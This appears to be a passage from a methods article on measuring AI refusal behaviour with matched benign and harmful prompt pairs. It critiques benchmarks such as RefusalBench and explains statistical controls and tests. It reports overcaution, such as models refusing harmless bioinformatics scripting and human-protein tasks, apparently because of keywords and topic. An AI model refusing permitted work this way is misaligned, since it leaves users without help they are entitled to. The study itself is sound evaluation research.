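Editing the text of a biology request to make it a fraud request cannot ensure that the two are equally dangerous. The sentence "Explain how to obtain [item]" works in both domains, but replacing a pathogen with a stolen card number changes who could be hurt, how badly, how much skill the user would still need and how much the answer adds to what is already public.

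Pairing within a domain avoids this problem at the first step, because both prompts use the domain's vocabulary, draw on the same specialist knowledge and pass through the same provider's filter. If a filter blocks every request that mentions a virus, it blocks both prompts in a pair about viruses, and the benchmark correctly records that the difference in harm did not affect the outcome.

Comparing the pairs across domains still raises the question of equal severity, and there are two honest ways to deal with it. One is to ask experts for ratings. Biologists who rate biology prompts and fraud investigators who rate fraud prompts may use the same five-point scale differently, so some people need to judge requests from both. Researchers could show them one request from each domain and ask which would be worse to answer. The Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Rasch model, turns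 many such choices into a severity score $s$ for each request:

$$P(A \text{ judged worse than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If 73% of raters think answering request A would be worse than answering request B, A scores one unit higher. Researchers could then select biology and fraud pairs whose harmful prompts have similar scores and whose benign prompts also have similar scores.

Raters' scores depend on their values as well as their expertise. A biology request might have a tiny chance of contributing to thousands of deaths, while a fraud request has a good chance of costing one person their savings. People can agree on both probabilities and still disagree about which is worse. An average rating hides this disagreement, so researchers should report how much the raters differed and whether the result changes when they use only one group's ratings.

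The other option is to count differences in severity as part of the domain effect. The benchmark then shows that a model responds more strongly to the harm in these biology prompts than in these fraud prompts, but not whether the subject or the severity is responsible. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how a model treats typical dangerous requests in each field.

### RefusalBench: changing the protein

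Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench's triples by editing the target:

1. They chose a task frame, such as designing a protein that binds to a given target, with a fixed set of subtasks.
2. They took the benign target from Open Targets, a database of human proteins that matter for drug development, and the other two from the reviewed part of UniProt, a general protein database.
3. They assigned risk tiers by rule, using the organism's required containment level, official lists of dangerous organisms and UniProt's keyword for toxins.
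4. They inserted each target into the frame and checked the prompts' length and vocabulary.
5. They froze the prompts before testing any model.

Fixed rules let other researchers reproduce the tiers without anyone having to judge by intuition which prompts are dangerous. However, the paper gives conflicting rules for organisms that need the second-highest containment level. Its main description puts them in the borderline tier, but in its description of the positive controls, that level is enough for the dual-use tier. Under the second rule, the borderline target in the paper's printed example, which comes from the tuberculosis bacterium, would be dual-use.

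A bigger problem is that the rules classify the protein rather than the request. In the printed example, the dual-use task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein could be part of a diagnostic test or an antidote, so it isn't obvious that a model should decline. Weidener and colleagues deliberately kept a legitimate research context in this tier and acknowledge that independent experts would have to judge which refusals were warranted.

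The tier also changes along with the kind of organism, from human to pathogen, so a model that refuses more requests about microbes in general would seem to recognise danger. The three tiers help to reveal this:

| Model | Human protein (benign) | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% |

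Grok's refusals rise by 79 points, about 51 of them in the step from human proteins to borderline pathogens. GPT-5.5's refusals rise only at the next step. Adding proteins from harmless microbes, such as baker's yeast, would show how much of Grok's first jump is a response to danger.

### Where the triples leak

Weidener and colleagues state that only the target and its regulatory status change within a triple. Their printed example shows other differences:

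| Element | Benign prompt | Dual-use prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "generate" | "develop" |
| Required binding strength | low-nanomolar | sub-nanomolar, which is tighter |
| Output | "Specify a protocol" | "Outline a methodology" |
| Structure-prediction tool | ESMFold | RoseTTAFold |
| Description of the target | a kinase (a type of enzyme) | a toxin and "select agent" |

The opening phrases differ as well. Some of these differences may have opposite effects. Tighter binding is harder to achieve, which might make a model hedge more on the dual-use prompt, but a protocol sounds more specific than an outline, which might lead to more refusals of the benign one. If the phrases were chosen at random for each prompt, their effects should roughly average out over 47 triples, but they won't if tighter binding always appears in the dual-use version.

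The words "select agent" can't be a random difference, because they refer to a US government list of dangerous organisms and toxins, and RefusalBench's rules put every target on that list in the dual-use tier. A filter could therefore recognise at least some dual-use prompts from this phrase alone.

Weidener and colleagues report a vocabulary audit that found no technical keywords exclusive to one tier. This is hard to reconcile with the printed prompt, unless the audit ignored descriptions of the target or the phrase also appears in lower tiers by mistake. The audit's standard is also weak. If the word "toxin" appeared in 40 dual-use prompts and one benign prompt, it wouldn't be exclusive to either tier, but it would still be an excellent clue to a prompt's tier.

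Deleting "select agent" from the prompts and running them again would show how much the phrase affects refusals. Weidener and colleagues didn't remove or vary keywords, and they accept that they can't fully rule out a keyword explanation. They counter that Anthropic's models refused benign enzyme-design prompts far more often than benign structure-prediction prompts, although both concern harmless human proteins. This shows that the target's name isn't the only influence, but not how much of the difference *between* tiers comes from names and labels.

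### A schema with tighter control of wording

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled wording more strictly. They wanted to know whether models process "I don't know" and "I shouldn't help" in the same way, so they needed prompts for both kinds of refusal that were otherwise alike. Their schema narrows a request in stages:

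1. The category is a broad subject, such as access to personal data. They used 20 categories and dropped any for which they couldn't write comparable prompts.
2. The frame is the action that the user wants, such as looking up contact details.
3. The template is the sentence form, such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?"
4. The anchor is a content word that has to stay, here "phone number".
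5. The trigger is the reason to refuse. One version asks about a fictional character, who has no phone number to find, and the other about a private individual.
6. Each version gets a control, made by a minimal edit that removes the trigger. The controls here ask about the Library of Congress and the management office of the user's building.

Frames and templates serve different purposes. "How can I get access to [target]?" looks much like the phone-number template but is a request for a different action, so a pair that used one of each would look well matched even though the requested actions differed.

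The generation instructions also banned words like "illegally", "hack" and "without permission" from the questions, so the harm had to come from the target and the situation. By contrast, RefusalBench's "select agent" label makes the risk explicit.

To enforce minimal edits, Son and colleagues required each control to have a word overlap of at least 0.5 with its source. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words in both prompts by the number in either:

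$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Even an example they gave the language model as a good control falls short of this. The question about the fictional character and the one about the Library of Congress share 8 of 18 distinct words, an overlap of 0.44, because the character's name and book title are long. The index measures shared spelling, not similarity of meaning or difficulty. It helps catch careless rewrites, but a pair can pass and still differ in the one word that most affects a filter's decision.

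Son and colleagues started with 600 candidate pairs. They kept 475 after applying fixed rules and 384 after a language model judged their quality. Of these, 269 received two acceptable controls. Finally, they kept only the 213 sets for which all six models under study refused both versions with a trigger and answered both controls.

That last filter makes sense for studying what happens inside a model when it refuses, but the filtered data can't be used to measure how often those six models refuse, because by construction they refuse 100% of the triggered prompts and 0% of the controls. The surviving sets are also unevenly spread across domains, with 22 on fabricating official messages, 13 on cybersecurity abuse and 8 on biological and chemical risk. Comparing domains would require going back to the unfiltered sets and writing more for the smaller categories.

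The schema would be useful for that purpose because one template can serve several domains. Asking "How can I get access to [target]?" in both biology and cybersecurity would match the prompts in sentence form but not in severity.

### Boundary pairs: changing the requested act

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) keep the topic fixed and change the requested act in *Safety for Whom?*, which is unrelated to the audio-input study with the same main title. They wanted the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. For each topic, a generator wrote one prompt asking for facts or explanation and another asking for persuasion, propaganda or incitement. It aimed to make the harmful prompt clearly objectionable in 40% of cases, borderline in 40% and a mixture in the remaining 20%.

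Setting such a mix in advance is a good way to keep one domain from getting all the blatant requests. It doesn't equalise severity, because a "clear" case of political persuasion may be much less dangerous than a "clear" case in biology. The policy behind the labels is also debatable. One prompt labelled harmful asks for an argument that Pakistan's army should be disbanded, which many people would consider ordinary political speech. López-Ávila and colleagues accept that the boundary is up to whoever deploys the model.

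The two pairs they print show that the wording of an act edit can give away which prompt is harmful. Both benign prompts are questions beginning with "What", and both harmful prompts are commands. A rule that refuses commands and answers questions would get all four right without detecting any manipulation. The two prompts about Australian refugee policy each have 17 words but share only about a quarter of their distinct words, so the pair would fail Son and colleagues' overlap rule.

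Another defect in the pair about Pakistan is that its benign question refers to a 2019 military coup that never happened. A model might decline to answer because the premise is false, and a grader could count that as over-refusal.

These leaks affect how to read the paper's main result on pairs. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 benign prompts of this kind to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals of benign prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model may have learned to distinguish information from manipulation or, if most pairs resemble the printed ones, it may have learned that political prompts phrased as questions are fine to answer. Testing it on benign questions rewritten as commands ("Explain the role of...") and harmful commands rewritten as questions would show which.

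The paper's analysis of prompt length compares two versions of the model, one trained on harmful prompts of controlled length and the other on the harmful halves of the pairs, whose length wasn't controlled. The version trained on controlled lengths refused more harmful political prompts in all four length groups, and its lead was largest for prompts of two to eight words. This suggests that training should include short prompts, but it doesn't show whether the harmful and benign halves of a pair are equally long.

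López-Ávila and colleagues built a similar collection on a second topic, religion, but didn't use it in any experiment. In it, 78.5% of the harmful pair prompts have more than 15 words, compared with 61.7% of the benign ones. This suggests that harmful and benign prompts may differ in length, but the evidence is weak because the two files differ greatly in size and aren't matched row by row.

### Testing for equality instead of difference

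Weidener and colleagues compared prompt lengths between tiers using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two groups in the share of prompts shorter than a given length. They found no statistically significant differences and concluded that length could not explain the tiers' different refusal rates.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two groups are equal, especially when the groups are small. With 47 prompts per tier, the largest gap has to reach about 28 percentage points to be significant on this test. The benchmark would pass even if 60% of benign prompts and 35% of dual-use prompts had fewer than 70 words. The test also doesn't compare prompts within each triple, so two tiers can have identical length distributions even if the prompts in each triple differ a lot in length.

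An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that they would consider harmless. They then run one test of whether the true difference is above the negative margin and another of whether it is below the positive one. Both have to succeed. In practice, this means that the 90% confidence interval for the average difference within pairs must lie entirely inside the margin:

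$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average difference, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $t$ is a constant of about 1.68 for 47 pairs.

Suppose the harmful prompts in 47 pairs are on average 4 words longer, with a standard deviation of 15 words. An ordinary test gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, so the difference isn't significant. But the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 words, so if the equivalence margin is 5 words, the researchers can't claim that the lengths are equivalent. If the average difference were 1 word, they could, because the interval would run from −2.7 to 4.7 words, which is within the margin.

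The margin should depend on how much the feature affects refusals. If a pilot test on benign prompts shows that 20 extra words barely change the refusal rate, a margin of 5 words is needlessly strict. For a word like "toxin", even a small difference in frequency may be too large. The same method works for any measurable feature, such as reading level, number of subtasks or difficulty rating.

### Guessing the tier from style

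Checking features one at a time can miss a combination of small differences, but a text classifier can check them all together. Researchers hide the words that carry the harm, such as the names and descriptions of the targets, and train the classifier to predict from the remaining text whether a prompt is harmful. They then test it on unseen pairs. If it does no better than chance, the style of the remaining text reveals little about the tier.

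A classifier that checks only for a question mark would label both printed boundary pairs correctly. On RefusalBench, a classifier might learn something from phrases like "Specify a protocol", if these differ between tiers.

This check is also less reliable on a small benchmark. With RefusalBench's 94 benign and dual-use prompts, a classifier guessing at random would score between roughly 40% and 60% in most tests, so a score of 58% could be chance. With the 3,078 prompts in the held-out boundary pairs, the range is about 48% to 52%. A weak classifier may also miss differences that a large language model would detect.

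Even if a classifier can guess a prompt's tier from its style, the style may not affect refusals. To find out, researchers can compare how often a model refuses the benign prompts that the classifier mistakes for harmful with how often it refuses the other benign prompts. If it refuses the mistaken ones more often, the style probably matters. Researchers can then rewrite the phrases that revealed the tier and repeat the check.

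### Ratings by people who don't know the tier

Difficulty and realism are harder to measure automatically, so researchers can ask specialists to rate how hard each task is, how clear the prompt is and whether a real person would write it. The raters should see the prompts one at a time, in random order and without their labels, because a rater who sees a pair side by side knows what the pair is meant to show.

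Full blinding is often impossible because a specialist recognises a dangerous toxin by name. For difficulty ratings, researchers can replace the name with "protein A" and supply only the technical facts that affect the task, such as the protein's size and whether its structure is known. A separate group should then rate harm with the names restored. Otherwise, a rater who finds a request disturbing may also rate it as less realistic or more difficult.

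The human checks in these papers are more limited. Son and colleagues had people review 75 of their sets for a clear distinction between the two reasons to refuse, a good match and natural wording. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 between the human and automated reviews. Kappa would be zero if the automated review had approved every set in the sample, however often the humans agreed with it. So the sample presumably included some rejected sets, or the reviews used a finer scale than pass and fail. This makes the 0.82 hard to interpret as a measure of the final dataset's quality. López-Ávila and colleagues describe only an inspection tool that samples ten examples per dataset by default, with no independent reviewers or measure of agreement.

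Son and colleagues also tested whether prompts produced similar internal states in a model only because they shared a template. If so, they reasoned, the two controls should be at least as similar to each other as the two refused prompts. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was 0.938 for the controls and 0.898 for the refused prompts. This is what the template explanation predicts, although they take it as ruling that explanation out. Their main analysis is less vulnerable to this problem because it subtracts each control from its refused partner, which removes much of the template's effect.

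### Deciding what to exclude

Every check finds some bad pairs, and researchers should set the rules for dropping them before seeing how the models respond. A rule might exclude a pair if its two difficulty ratings differ by more than one point, or if two of three raters find either prompt unrealistic. Researchers should apply the same rules in every domain and report how many pairs they dropped from each.

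Choosing pairs after seeing the responses can create a false difference in refusal rates or enlarge a real one. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of benign ones, independently within pairs. If researchers drop every pair in which it answers the harmful prompt or refuses the benign one, 64% of the pairs remain. In these, the model refuses every harmful prompt and no benign ones, so the difference in refusal rates rises from 60 points to 100. New models that resemble it would also look better than they should. If researchers apply this filter in biology but not in fraud, the model will seem better at distinguishing harmful from benign prompts in biology.

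Weidener and colleagues avoided this by freezing their prompts before they saw any results. This ensures that nobody adjusted the match to suit the results, though it doesn't improve a poor match.

### Why no match is perfect

Even a careful pair has to differ in some words, because a model's only evidence of what a user wants is its input, and identical prompts in identical contexts would be equally harmful. The words that make one prompt harmful are also the most likely to trigger a filter by themselves. So $\lambda$ can be small, but researchers can't show from a single pair that it is zero.

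The best reply to this objection is to use several kinds of edit. A target edit leaks through names and an act edit through the type of task. Purpose edits leak through blatant motives, and context edits through length and reading comprehension. It would be a coincidence if such different errors all favoured the same domain by the same amount. Here is an invented example, with the rise in refusals from benign to harmful prompts:

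| Edit | Biology | Fraud | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 62 points | 45 points | 17 points |
| Requested act | 55 points | 41 points | 14 points |
| Purpose | 38 points | 22 points | 16 points |
| Context | 30 points | 17 points | 13 points |

The rises vary widely because the edits add different amounts of harm and leak in different ways. The difference between the domains barely changes from edit to edit, so it probably doesn't come from details such as pathogen names. Those names would be the likely explanation if the difference were 17 points with the target edit and about zero with the other three.

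Son and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, repeating their analysis with 125 matched sets derived from XSTest. For each of the two kinds of refusal, they measured how Qwen3.5-9B's internal state shifts from the control prompt to the refused one, then compared the directions of the two shifts. The similarity was 0.781 on their own prompts and 0.756 on the new ones, where 1 means the same direction, so the finding doesn't depend on the details of one prompt set.

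The sets can still share errors if they have a common source. One language model may write all the harmful prompts in the same tone, or every kind of edit may add alarming words to biology prompts but not to fraud prompts. Agreement between the sets is more convincing when different people write each set and at least one set keeps the harmful prompts free of alarming words.

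## What do negative and positive controls show?

Researchers can find errors that several sets of matched pairs share by running the same test on questions whose answers they already know. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a handbook chapter on research with health records, calls these questions controls. Negative controls, where the effect under study should be absent, reveal biases. Positive controls, where the effect should be present, show whether the test can detect it.

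### The idea from epidemiology

Suppose people who get a flu vaccine die less often the following winter. The vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. To find out, a researcher can check whether vaccinated people also break their legs less often. A flu vaccine can't prevent fractures, so a difference would suggest the two groups differed from the start.

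Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, popularised this method in epidemiology. They took the idea from laboratory work, where experimenters often repeat a procedure without its key ingredient. As Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, explain, their definition has two conditions:

1. The cause under study has no effect on the control.
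2. The suspected bias affects the control as well as the main result.

Broken legs meet both conditions if frail people are less likely to get vaccinated and more likely to fall. Surname length meets only the first. It would be the same in both groups even if the vaccinated people were much healthier, so it could not reveal the bias.

Researchers rarely defend the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of them explained why the control should share the bias, and 43.5% didn't say what type of bias they were looking for.

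### Controls for a refusal study

If a refusal study measures the effect of harm, its negative controls should be harmless prompts that keep the vocabulary, length or format that might cause refusals on their own. Repeated runs and paraphrases instead keep the amount of harm constant, so refusal rates should stay constant too.

| Control | Expected result | What a different result reveals | What it misses |
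|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks in the domain's vocabulary | Almost no refusals | A model or filter that reacts to the subject or its words | Errors that affect only harmful prompts |
| Neutral paraphrases of a prompt | The same refusal rate for each | Sensitivity to wording | The effect of words that every paraphrase keeps |
| Repeated runs of a prompt | The same type of response each time | Random variation in the model or the grader | Any bias that is the same in every run |
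| Tasks with no domain content | Almost no refusals | General faults, such as a system prompt that makes the model refuse everything | Anything tied to the domain |
| A model without safety training | No refusals on safety grounds | Failed or incomplete answers that the grader mistakes for refusals | Refusals that the grader overlooks |

Tasks with no domain content are easy to write, but few of the suspected biases affect them. They are more useful if they match the domain's prompts in length and format. If a grader labels a long table of unit conversions as a non-response, it will probably mislabel long biology answers too.

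Paraphrases fail the first condition if they change the request. This is a real risk, as the synonym test by Zhang and colleagues showed.

### Repeated runs and paraphrases

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each prompt 20 times, five at each of four temperature settings, which control how random the output is. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

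Between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label within five runs at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word and repeated runs should be identical. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in hardware calculations and partly to the judge, which alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes in one model. Grading the same response twice is a simple way to measure how much the judge contributes.

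The number of prompts that change label depends on how many times researchers run each one. If a model departs from its usual response to a prompt 5% of the time, the prompt has a 23% chance of changing label at least once in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. Researchers can therefore compare these counts across studies only if the studies used the same number of runs per prompt.

Random changes tend to cancel out over many prompts, but they may be more common in some domains than in others. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this standard, 89% of copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. The categories are rough because they come from keyword matching. Still, a tester who runs each prompt once should expect a less repeatable result for copyright than for self-harm.

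A tester can make a negative control from repeated runs by treating the first and second runs of every prompt as if they came from different domains. The true gap in refusal rates between the two sets of runs is zero. If gaps of four percentage points are common in this comparison, a four-point gap between biology and fraud could easily be noise. Comparisons between real domains are noisier still, because their prompts also differ.

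Paraphrasing the prompts shows how much a result depends on their wording. Suppose repeated runs of one set of prompts give refusal rates between 58% and 62%, while five paraphrased versions of the set range from 45% to 75%. A ten-point gap between domains could then come from wording alone. Weidener and colleagues didn't test paraphrases of the RefusalBench prompts.

### RefusalBench's scripting control

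The negative control in RefusalBench is five of the 47 triples, which cover bioinformatics scripting (writing code to process biological data). Weidener and colleagues expected a well-calibrated model to refuse almost none of these prompts at any risk level. According to their methods section, refusals of these prompts would indicate a general sensitivity to biology as a topic.

Anthropic's four models refused many of them. This table compares scripting with the other seven task types, weighted by their number of prompts:

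| Refusals by Anthropic's models | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripting | 27% | 35% | 100% |
| Other task types | 47% | 100% | 100% |

Weidener and colleagues focus on the 35%, which they attribute to a deliberate policy of treating code about pathogen data as less dangerous than the design of pathogen proteins. They leave open whether the policy is wise, since a script that runs design tools may be about as useful as a design.

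Alternatively, the control may have failed because its prompts still name dangerous organisms and toxins. A negative control has to lack the effect under study, but a script about a tightly regulated toxin may carry some real risk. This would explain why Anthropic's models refused every dual-use scripting prompt. A policy that exempts code could explain those refusals only if the exemption doesn't apply above a certain level of risk.

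Only the benign scripting prompts are a proper negative control for harm. Anthropic's models refused 27% of them, which, by the benchmark's rule, indicates a general sensitivity to biology.

The names of dangerous pathogens can't easily explain the borderline results, because the other borderline prompts also concern pathogens and Anthropic's models refused all of them. But the targets vary between triples, and the five pathogens in the scripting prompts may happen to be less alarming than the others.

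Each risk level has only five prompts, so a single prompt can strongly affect the refusal rate. The published rates imply that Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each refused about a fifth of the borderline scripting requests, as they would if they always refused the same one of the five prompts and never the other four. Opus 4.7 refused nearly two thirds. If Anthropic had a policy of exempting code, it applied much less to Opus 4.7. The paper reports a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁷⁵ for the difference between scripting and other tasks, but that calculation treats repeated runs of the same few prompts as independent evidence.

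OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed the control more clearly. It refused 73 of the 75 scripting requests (97%) across the three risk levels. Each level has 25 requests, so it refused at least 23 of the benign ones. The benign requests concern human proteins, so dangerous organisms can't explain these refusals, and neither can a lenient policy on code. The cause may be a phrase in the scripting prompts or the combination of code and biology.

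Several other models passed because they refused no benign prompts. With only five prompts, however, the 95% confidence interval for such a model's true refusal rate extends to 43%, even if repeated runs always agree. A control this small can therefore reveal a large bias but can't rule one out.

RefusalBench originally had another control, protocol design, which Weidener and colleagues later reclassified as an ordinary task. Anthropic's models refused 25% of the benign protocol-design prompts and all of the others. The plan for the system-prompt test still lists protocol design as a control and already includes refusal rates from the main experiment, which suggests that the reclassification came after the main results. The paper doesn't explain the change. Researchers should keep a failed control in its original role, since reclassifying it makes the failure easy to miss.

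Swapping targets between tasks would help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could put the pathogens from the design prompts into the scripting prompts, and vice versa. Each task's refusal rate should stay about the same if Anthropic's policy distinguishes code from design, but change with the pathogens if the names matter. Researchers could also put the same names into a task with no biological use, such as sorting a list alphabetically. If a model refuses that, the names are almost certainly the reason.

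### RefusalBench's positive control

A grader that never recognises a refusal would pass every negative control. More generally, Bots and colleagues warn that negative controls can be poor at detecting errors that shrink a real effect, and suggest that positive controls may detect these better.

Weidener and colleagues made 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Each had to meet five criteria:

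- The target comes from a high-risk source.
- The request openly aims to increase a harmful property.
- It asks for a procedure or something else the user can act on.
- It has no defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose.
- It is specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that a model should refuse.

These prompts differ from the dual-use prompts mainly in having no legitimate purpose. The prompts are secret, which keeps dangerous requests out of circulation but also prevents outsiders from checking them. Three of the criteria required human judgement, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between reviewers.

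Each of the 19 models received every prompt five times, for a total of 75 trials. Eight models refused in at least 95% of trials: Anthropic's four, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once. The other eight refused in between 9.3% and 89.3% of trials.

Positive controls help to interpret low refusal rates on other prompts. Gemini refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts but 96.0% of the positive controls, so it does refuse when a biology request is blatant enough. Llama refused almost nothing in either set, so its answers to the dual-use prompts don't show that it judged the risk acceptable.

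High refusal rates on positive controls are harder to interpret. Kimi refused every positive control, but it also refused most benign prompts, and a model that refuses everything would pass any positive control. All the refusals from Anthropic's models were filter messages, so for them the positive controls test the whole access path rather than the model alone.

Even a perfect score doesn't establish that a model meets the 95% standard. The paper's confidence interval for 75 refusals out of 75 starts at 95.1%, but it is again calculated as if repeated runs were independent. If all five runs of a prompt always agree, there are effectively only 15 observations, and the interval starts at 80%. The paper also applies its standard loosely. Some of its tables place NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, at 89.3%, in the top group, but Weidener and colleagues' leaderboard doesn't.

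### Why did GPT-5.4 Mini refuse the milder prompts more often?

GPT-5.4 Mini refused 10.7% of the positive controls and 42.1% of the dual-use prompts, which are supposed to be less dangerous. No other model refused the dual-use prompts more often than the positive controls.

Part of the difference probably comes from the grading method. Three judge models graded the main benchmark, but a phrase matcher graded the positive controls. It searched the first 600 characters of each response for strong refusal phrases, and also counted empty and filtered responses as refusals. It could easily miss indirect refusals, which account for 14.9 points of Mini's 42.1% refusal rate on dual-use prompts. Without them, the rate would be 27.2%, still well above 10.7%, so missed indirect refusals can explain about half of the gap.

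To justify using the phrase matcher, Weidener and colleagues compared it with the judges on 150 responses from the main benchmark, and the two agreed on 97.3%. The matcher missed four refusals, all of them hedged. The reported Cohen's kappa of 0.941 implies that the sample contained about 54 refusals, so the matcher missed roughly 7% of them. It would probably miss a larger share of Mini's refusals, because over a third of those on dual-use prompts were indirect.

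The prompt templates may also contribute, because their fixed text is generic and all the biological detail comes from the inserted names. Mini may need more context to detect danger, or it may answer a generic request in general terms, which the matcher would count as help. But other models seem to detect the danger in these templates. Nemotron, for example, refused 6.8% of the dual-use prompts and 89.3% of the positive controls.

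Researchers could run two checks without new responses from Mini. The three judges could grade its 75 stored answers. Because every positive control uses a target from the main benchmark, researchers could also compare Mini's refusals on the same 15 targets in both sets. If the gap persists after both checks, the likely cause is the wording or purpose of the requests. Weidener and colleagues may be right to suggest that recognising blatant danger and distinguishing between matched prompts are separate skills, but it's premature to conclude this from Mini's results while the two sets have different graders.

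### What to do when a control fails

When a negative control fails, researchers should draw a narrower conclusion. If a model refuses many harmless biology tasks, it may be strict about biology in general, so a high refusal rate on harmful tasks doesn't show that it is especially strict about dangerous biology. Researchers can use the other controls to help find the cause, then fix the prompts or the grader and repeat the test.

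When a positive control fails, the first step is to check the grader. If people confirm that the model did answer the requests, its refusal rates will probably be close to zero in every domain, so comparing them will reveal little about which domain it treats more strictly. Each domain also needs its own positive control, because a grader that recognises refusals in biology may miss them in fraud.

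Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that a negative control may pick up a bias that doesn't affect the main result, and that it may show no bias because opposing biases cancel out. As an example of the first problem, a filter that reacts to code could make a scripting control fail without affecting any design prompt.

It is tempting to correct a result by subtracting the control. Suppose a model refuses harmful biology requests 30 points more often than harmful fraud requests, and harmless biology tasks 10 points more often than harmless fraud tasks. Subtraction leaves a gap of 20 points. To see when this is valid, let $G$ be the gap on harmful requests, $\tau$ the part of it due to the domain's harmful content, and $\beta$ the bias. Let $N$ be the gap on the control tasks, which consists only of their own bias, $\beta_c$. Then

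$$G - N = \tau + (\beta - \beta_c)$$

The result equals $\tau$ only if the two biases are the same size in percentage points. Penning de Vries and Groenwold call this assumption additive equi-confounding.

In their example with two sources of bias, the error depends on how strongly the control reacts to each one. Say alarming vocabulary adds 12 points to the main gap and a filter adds 10. If the control reacts to the filter just as strongly but to the vocabulary only half as strongly, subtraction leaves an error of

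$$(1-0.5)\times 12 + (1-1)\times 10 = 6 \text{ points}$$

RefusalBench shows that subtracting a control's result can mislead. From benign to dual-use prompts, refusals by Anthropic's models rose by 73 points on scripting, the control, and by 53 points on the other tasks. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives −20 points, which wrongly suggests that danger made these models less likely to refuse. The calculation fails because the dual-use scripting prompts carry some risk and because no rate can exceed 100%. Both kinds of task reached 100%, so scripting rose more only because it started lower.

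Subtracting the control's result makes sense only if the control contains none of the effect under study, both biases are equally large, the same grader judged all the responses, and the rates are not close to 0% or 100%. Subtraction also adds the control's sampling error, which is a serious problem with five prompts.

Bots and colleagues describe another approach, which uses many negative controls to estimate how large a false effect the study tends to produce. Its original applications in drug research used 37 and 67 controls. A refusal study could write 40 kinds of harmless task in a biology and a fraud version and measure the gap in refusals for each. Suppose the underlying biases average 6 points, with a standard deviation of 8, and the gap on harmful requests is 15 points, with a standard error of 5. An ordinary test divides 15 by 5 and gets 3, which is strong evidence of a difference.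 The calibrated test gives

$$z = \frac{15-6}{\sqrt{8^2+5^2}} \approx 0.95$$

This is weak evidence, with a *p*-value of about 0.34. The method assumes that the biases roughly follow a normal distribution and that the biases in the harmless tasks are representative of those in the harmful ones. The method also makes real differences easier to miss.

With only a few controls, averaging them can hide a problem. If one control shows a 15-point bias towards biology and another a 15-point bias towards fraud, the average is zero although both have failed. Bots and colleagues mention that researchers could rank the controls in advance by how well they meet the assumptions, so that they know which to trust if the results conflict. They also advise deciding beforehand what counts as a null result. A refusal study could, for example, treat a control as passed only if its whole confidence interval lies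 below 5%. That would take at least 73 different prompts, even if the model refused none of them.

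## How are paired results turned into a comparison between domains?

For each pair, researchers record whether the model refused the harmful prompt and whether it refused the benign one. To compare two domains, they first measure how much more often the model refuses harmful prompts than benign ones within each domain, and then compare those increases. The second step is harder because the result can depend on the unit of measurement, which responses count as independent, and how dangerous the harmful prompts are.

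### One domain

Here are invented results for one model on 100 biology pairs:

| | Refused the benign prompt | Answered the benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the harmful prompt | 18 | 52 |
| Answered the harmful prompt | 2 | 28 |

The model refused 70 of the 100 harmful prompts and 20 of the 100 benign ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. This difference comes entirely from the 54 pairs in which the model refused one prompt and not the other. It refused only the harmful prompt in 52 of those pairs and only the benign prompt in 2. In the remaining 46 pairs, it treated both prompts alike.

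McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If harm had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ pairs going one way and $c$ the other, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Subtracting 1 is a continuity correction, which makes the test slightly more cautious. The result here is 49²/54, or about 44.5, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

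The statistic would also be 44.5 if the 54 pairs came from a set of 10,000, although the rise would then be only half a point. Researchers should therefore report the rise itself with a confidence interval. For $n$ pairs, its standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the example this is 5.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 39 to 61 points.

### What changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7?

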